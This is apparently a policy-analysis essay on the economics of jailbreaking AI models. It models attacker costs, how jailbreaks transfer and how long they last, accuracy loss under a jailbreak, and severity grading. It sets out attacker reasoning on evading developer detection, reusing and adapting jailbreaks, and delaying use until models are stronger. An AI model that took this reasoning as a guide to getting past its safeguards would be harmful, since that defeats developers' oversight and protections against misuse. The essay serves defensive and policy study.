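**n > U / (B − c)**

If U is $5,000, B is $200 and c is $1, the right-hand side is 25.1, so the universal jailbreak becomes cheaper at 26 answers.

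| Answers needed | One universal jailbreak | Bespoke jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,001 | $200 |
| 10 | $5,010 | $2,000 |
| 25 | $5,025 | $5,000 |
| 26 | $5,026 | $5,200 |
| 100 | $5,100 | $20,000 |

Someone who wants to know about one flaw in one program would waste almost $5,000 on a universal jailbreak. But a person trying to build a weapon will probably have dozens of questions, some of which will come up only when a step goes wrong. With bespoke jailbreaks, they would have to stop and search for a new one for each question. Each search also adds failed attempts to the account's history, where the company's monitoring may connect them. Davies defines universal jailbreaks in terms of such projects, as recipes for harmful processes that take many interactions with a model.

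The company can make a universal jailbreak more expensive than bespoke ones by fixing it early. If it does so after 20 answers, the attacker has spent $5,020 on answers that would have cost $4,000 with bespoke jailbreaks. One fix blocks every use of a universal jailbreak, whereas an attacker with twenty bespoke jailbreaks loses only the ones the fix covers.

The break-even point also depends on the two search costs. If automation lowers B to $20, a $5,000 universal jailbreak needs 264 answers to pay for itself. FAR.AI's modeled costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are at most a few hundred dollars outside biology, so a universal jailbreak there would pay for itself within three answers if B stayed at $200. Bespoke jailbreaks are probably cheaper on those services too, so the real number of answers may be higher. Someone who copies a universal jailbreak for free saves money from the first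 answer.

### Other users

There is much less evidence on how well jailbreaks work for people who copy them. AISI's specialists needed about ten minutes to break one model with a public attack, so a jailbreak can pass easily between skilled users. Boko Haram's trainers reportedly taught their methods to whole groups, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. These reports describe people learning and using the methods, but they don't measure how often a novice given the same instructions gets a useful answer.

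Sharing a jailbreak also makes the developer more likely to notice it. Suppose each use has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the jailbreak to the developer. One person who asks 26 questions has a 2.6% chance of exposing it. If 50 people ask 26 questions each, the chance is about 73%. A group that wants a jailbreak to last has reason to limit who can use it, as both Boko Haram factions reportedly did by sending fighters' questions through small teams.

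### Other models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that an automated search on open-weight models could produce jailbreaks that also worked on other companies' hosted models. An attacker could therefore do the trial and error on a private computer, where no company could see it or close the attacker's account.

FAR.AI's results suggest that jailbreaks still transfer, but mainly between weakly defended services. Of the 500 candidate jailbreaks the expert made, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have worked on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. The expert had not tailored them to either model. None of the 500 worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

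In September 2025, a safety researcher noticed that a prompt written to generate training data could serve as a universal jailbreak. The researcher got it to work reliably on one model in two or three hours. Within about three days, it had worked on three of the four frontier models the researcher tried, without model-specific changes.

The researcher has not released the prompt, but later tested it with 179 harmful requests on models from seven companies. It worked for every request on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but for none on three newer Claude models. Without extended reasoning, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 complied with 99.4% of the requests, and its successor, K3, with about 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks. The researcher had reported the jailbreak to developers where possible, so some of them may have fixed this particular prompt. An unreported jailbreak might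 have worked for longer.

Models from different companies can differ in their data, safety training and separate filters, so comparing them rarely explains why a jailbreak transferred. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) isolated some of these causes. They took 75 small models that other researchers had built from 25 collections of text, with three training runs per collection. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collecting 20 responses to each.

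For every pair of models, they correlated how often each prompt got something other than a refusal. A correlation of 1 would mean the prompts that often broke one model also often broke the other.

| What differed between the two models | Correlation | How often the first model's most effective prompts worked on the second, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the examples in safety training | 0.984 | 99% |
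| The original training run, on the same text | 0.811 | 93% |
| The original training run and the text | 0.779 | 92% |

The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates kept its top rank in only 27% of cases when the model was retrained from scratch, compared with 67% when only the later training changed. An attacker who relies on one template may therefore have to switch. But switching seems easy, because the strongest prompts as a group lost only about 7% of their success (last column). Retraining a model from scratch just to make old jailbreaks fail would be extremely expensive and achieve very little.

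These models had at most a billion parameters and no separate classifiers, so the figures may not apply to large hosted models. When several models share a classifier, one exploit may get past the safeguards on all of them. The variants Zhu and colleagues found in a single run evaded detection on all three Claude models they tested behind Anthropic's classifiers.

### Later use

Shen and colleagues collected prompts from 131 online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. According to a history of jailbreaking by Failure First, five of the jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had lasted more than 240 days. That duration is better evidence of how long people kept sharing the prompt than of how long developers took to block it, because prompts can stay online after they stop working.

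Newer counts suggest that old jailbreaks now expire faster when a new model comes out. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by the security company 0DIN, which had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. Eleven of 0DIN's existing jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 the day it was released. The government's order cut the testing short, so the true number for Fable 5 was probably higher. Nobody has independently checked these counts. They are consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

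A defense can also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained on one month of conversations eventually became ineffective because people had moved on to different jailbreaks. Continuing to train it on newer examples worked better, as long as the new jailbreaks had something in common with the old ones.

The idea behind a jailbreak may keep working long after its exact wording stops. Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected, because they expected companies to have blocked the well-known versions but left the underlying mechanism usable. They didn't test the original wording for comparison, but their rewritten versions worked well on two of the four services, which shows that the ideas still worked there.

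An attacker's costs depend heavily on whether a blocked jailbreak can be adapted. Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 to discover, and the developer blocks the current version every week. If the attacker can adapt it for $200 each time, a year of access costs $15,200. If every fix forces the attacker to discover a new jailbreak, the same year costs $260,000. Peng and colleagues' experiments with rapid response suggest that developers can sometimes force attackers to start over.

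Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outsiders can't see how quickly companies respond to reports. The independent organization they propose would publish the time to fix for each model. The timing is unusually well documented for Amazon's bypass, which was fixed no more than 18 days after the government's order. It was probably fixed faster than most because the case had shut down a company's main product.

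### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker might also choose to wait. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on the timing of attacks, models someone who has a good jailbreak and expects more capable models to arrive. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value if it works grows by the same amount with every doubling of the models' abilities, which takes τ months. Waiting t months is then worth, relative to using the jailbreak now,

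**2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)**

The first part shrinks with time and the second grows. The best waiting time is about 1.44h − τ months, or zero if that is negative.

The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on measurements of how fast the length of tasks that AI models can complete is growing. If half of all jailbreaks survive for a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working but is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting raises its expected value by about 90%. If the half-life is two months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. Waiting is better only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

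Nobody knows the half-life of a private jailbreak, so the model can't establish that attackers are saving them. It also assumes that attackers can predict how long their jailbreaks will last. But it gives a reason to be cautious about public evidence, because the jailbreaks that researchers and companies see may not include the best ones. Shorter lifespans would also help by encouraging attackers to use their jailbreaks sooner, while AI models are less capable and developers can learn from what they see.

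### Are the answers any good?

A reusable jailbreak is of little use if it makes the model give wrong answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy is lost. It is hard to check whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, so they made models refuse harmless biology and math questions whose answers they knew. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They defined the tax as

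**(normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy**

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. It excludes refusals, because counting them as wrong answers would make a weak jailbreak look like a damaging one. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters normally solved 93.9% of a set of school math problems. Under one of the eight jailbreaks, it solved only about 8% of the problems it didn't refuse, a tax of 91%. Other jailbreaks had almost no tax. How well a jailbreak got past refusals did not predict how accurate the answers would be, and larger Llama models did not have a lower tax.

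Zhu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about model capability after testing 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of increasing strength, using five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The jailbreaks from the automated search reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

The difference may come from the jailbreaks as much as from the models. Most jailbreaks in the newer study disguised the text of a question, and weaker models often could not read the disguised text, while a stronger model can. In the older study, the most damaging jailbreaks had another model rewrite the question or its setting, which may work as well on a large model as on a small one. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

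Their study covers only their own company's models and uses harmless questions. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past current classifiers. The losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, and reached 40% in a preliminary test with a longer task.

Even a small loss matters over a long project. If a plan needs 20 correct answers and nobody checks them, a 7.7% loss on each reduces the chance of getting all 20 right to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and a 33.1% loss reduces it to about 1/3,000. Someone with the skill to test each answer can find the mistakes and ask again, so the tax protects mainly against beginners. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on it when arguing that a model is safe.

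### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale combines reach, usefulness and availability in one rating. Graders add up a jailbreak's scores on the four axes. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Axis | What gets a low score | Closest part of the cost formula |
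|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | The value of a success, which the formula omits |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | The number of successes that share F |
| Ease of weaponization | Each attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | c and s |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | F, for the next person who wants the jailbreak |

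Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. In December 2021, when supposedly nothing else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have rated high. Today the same behavior would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The axis also covers part of the jailbreak tax, because a technique scores lower if an expert has to sort its good answers from its bad ones.

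A jailbreak's lifespan has no scoring axis of its own, although it limits how many times anyone can use the jailbreak. Graders can raise the level if no fix is likely soon. They can also raise it for a single very dangerous result, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow. They can't lower it below the level the scores produce.

Adding the scores can hide differences between attackers. A secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts may get the same total as a public one that helps only a little. The public one is probably more useful to a petty criminal. An intelligence service that has already found the secret one has no reason to care how hard it is for others to find. The graders could use their extra discretion to correct for this, but only if they learn that such a group has the secret jailbreak.

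### Who does the grading?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. Developers like to announce that their safeguards have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as less serious than it is. They may also fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help prove negligence. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has found that developers listen to its reports but dispute the severity of what it finds and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

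A published scale makes such disputes easier to follow, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A developer can settle the rating by judging capability gain alone, since a zero on that axis overrides the others. Anthropic found that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, which would presumably put that bypass at or near zero. But the US government, which had seen the same report, considered the bypass serious enough to restrict the model.

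Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could still overrule the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Later, the independent organization would do the grading for all developers.

To measure how much of a model's ability a jailbreak releases, an outside grader would need to know what the model can do without its safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues have asked developers to give researchers access to versions without safeguards. Each new group with access would increase the risk of an unprotected model leaking, so developers would have to limit access to a few organizations with strong security.
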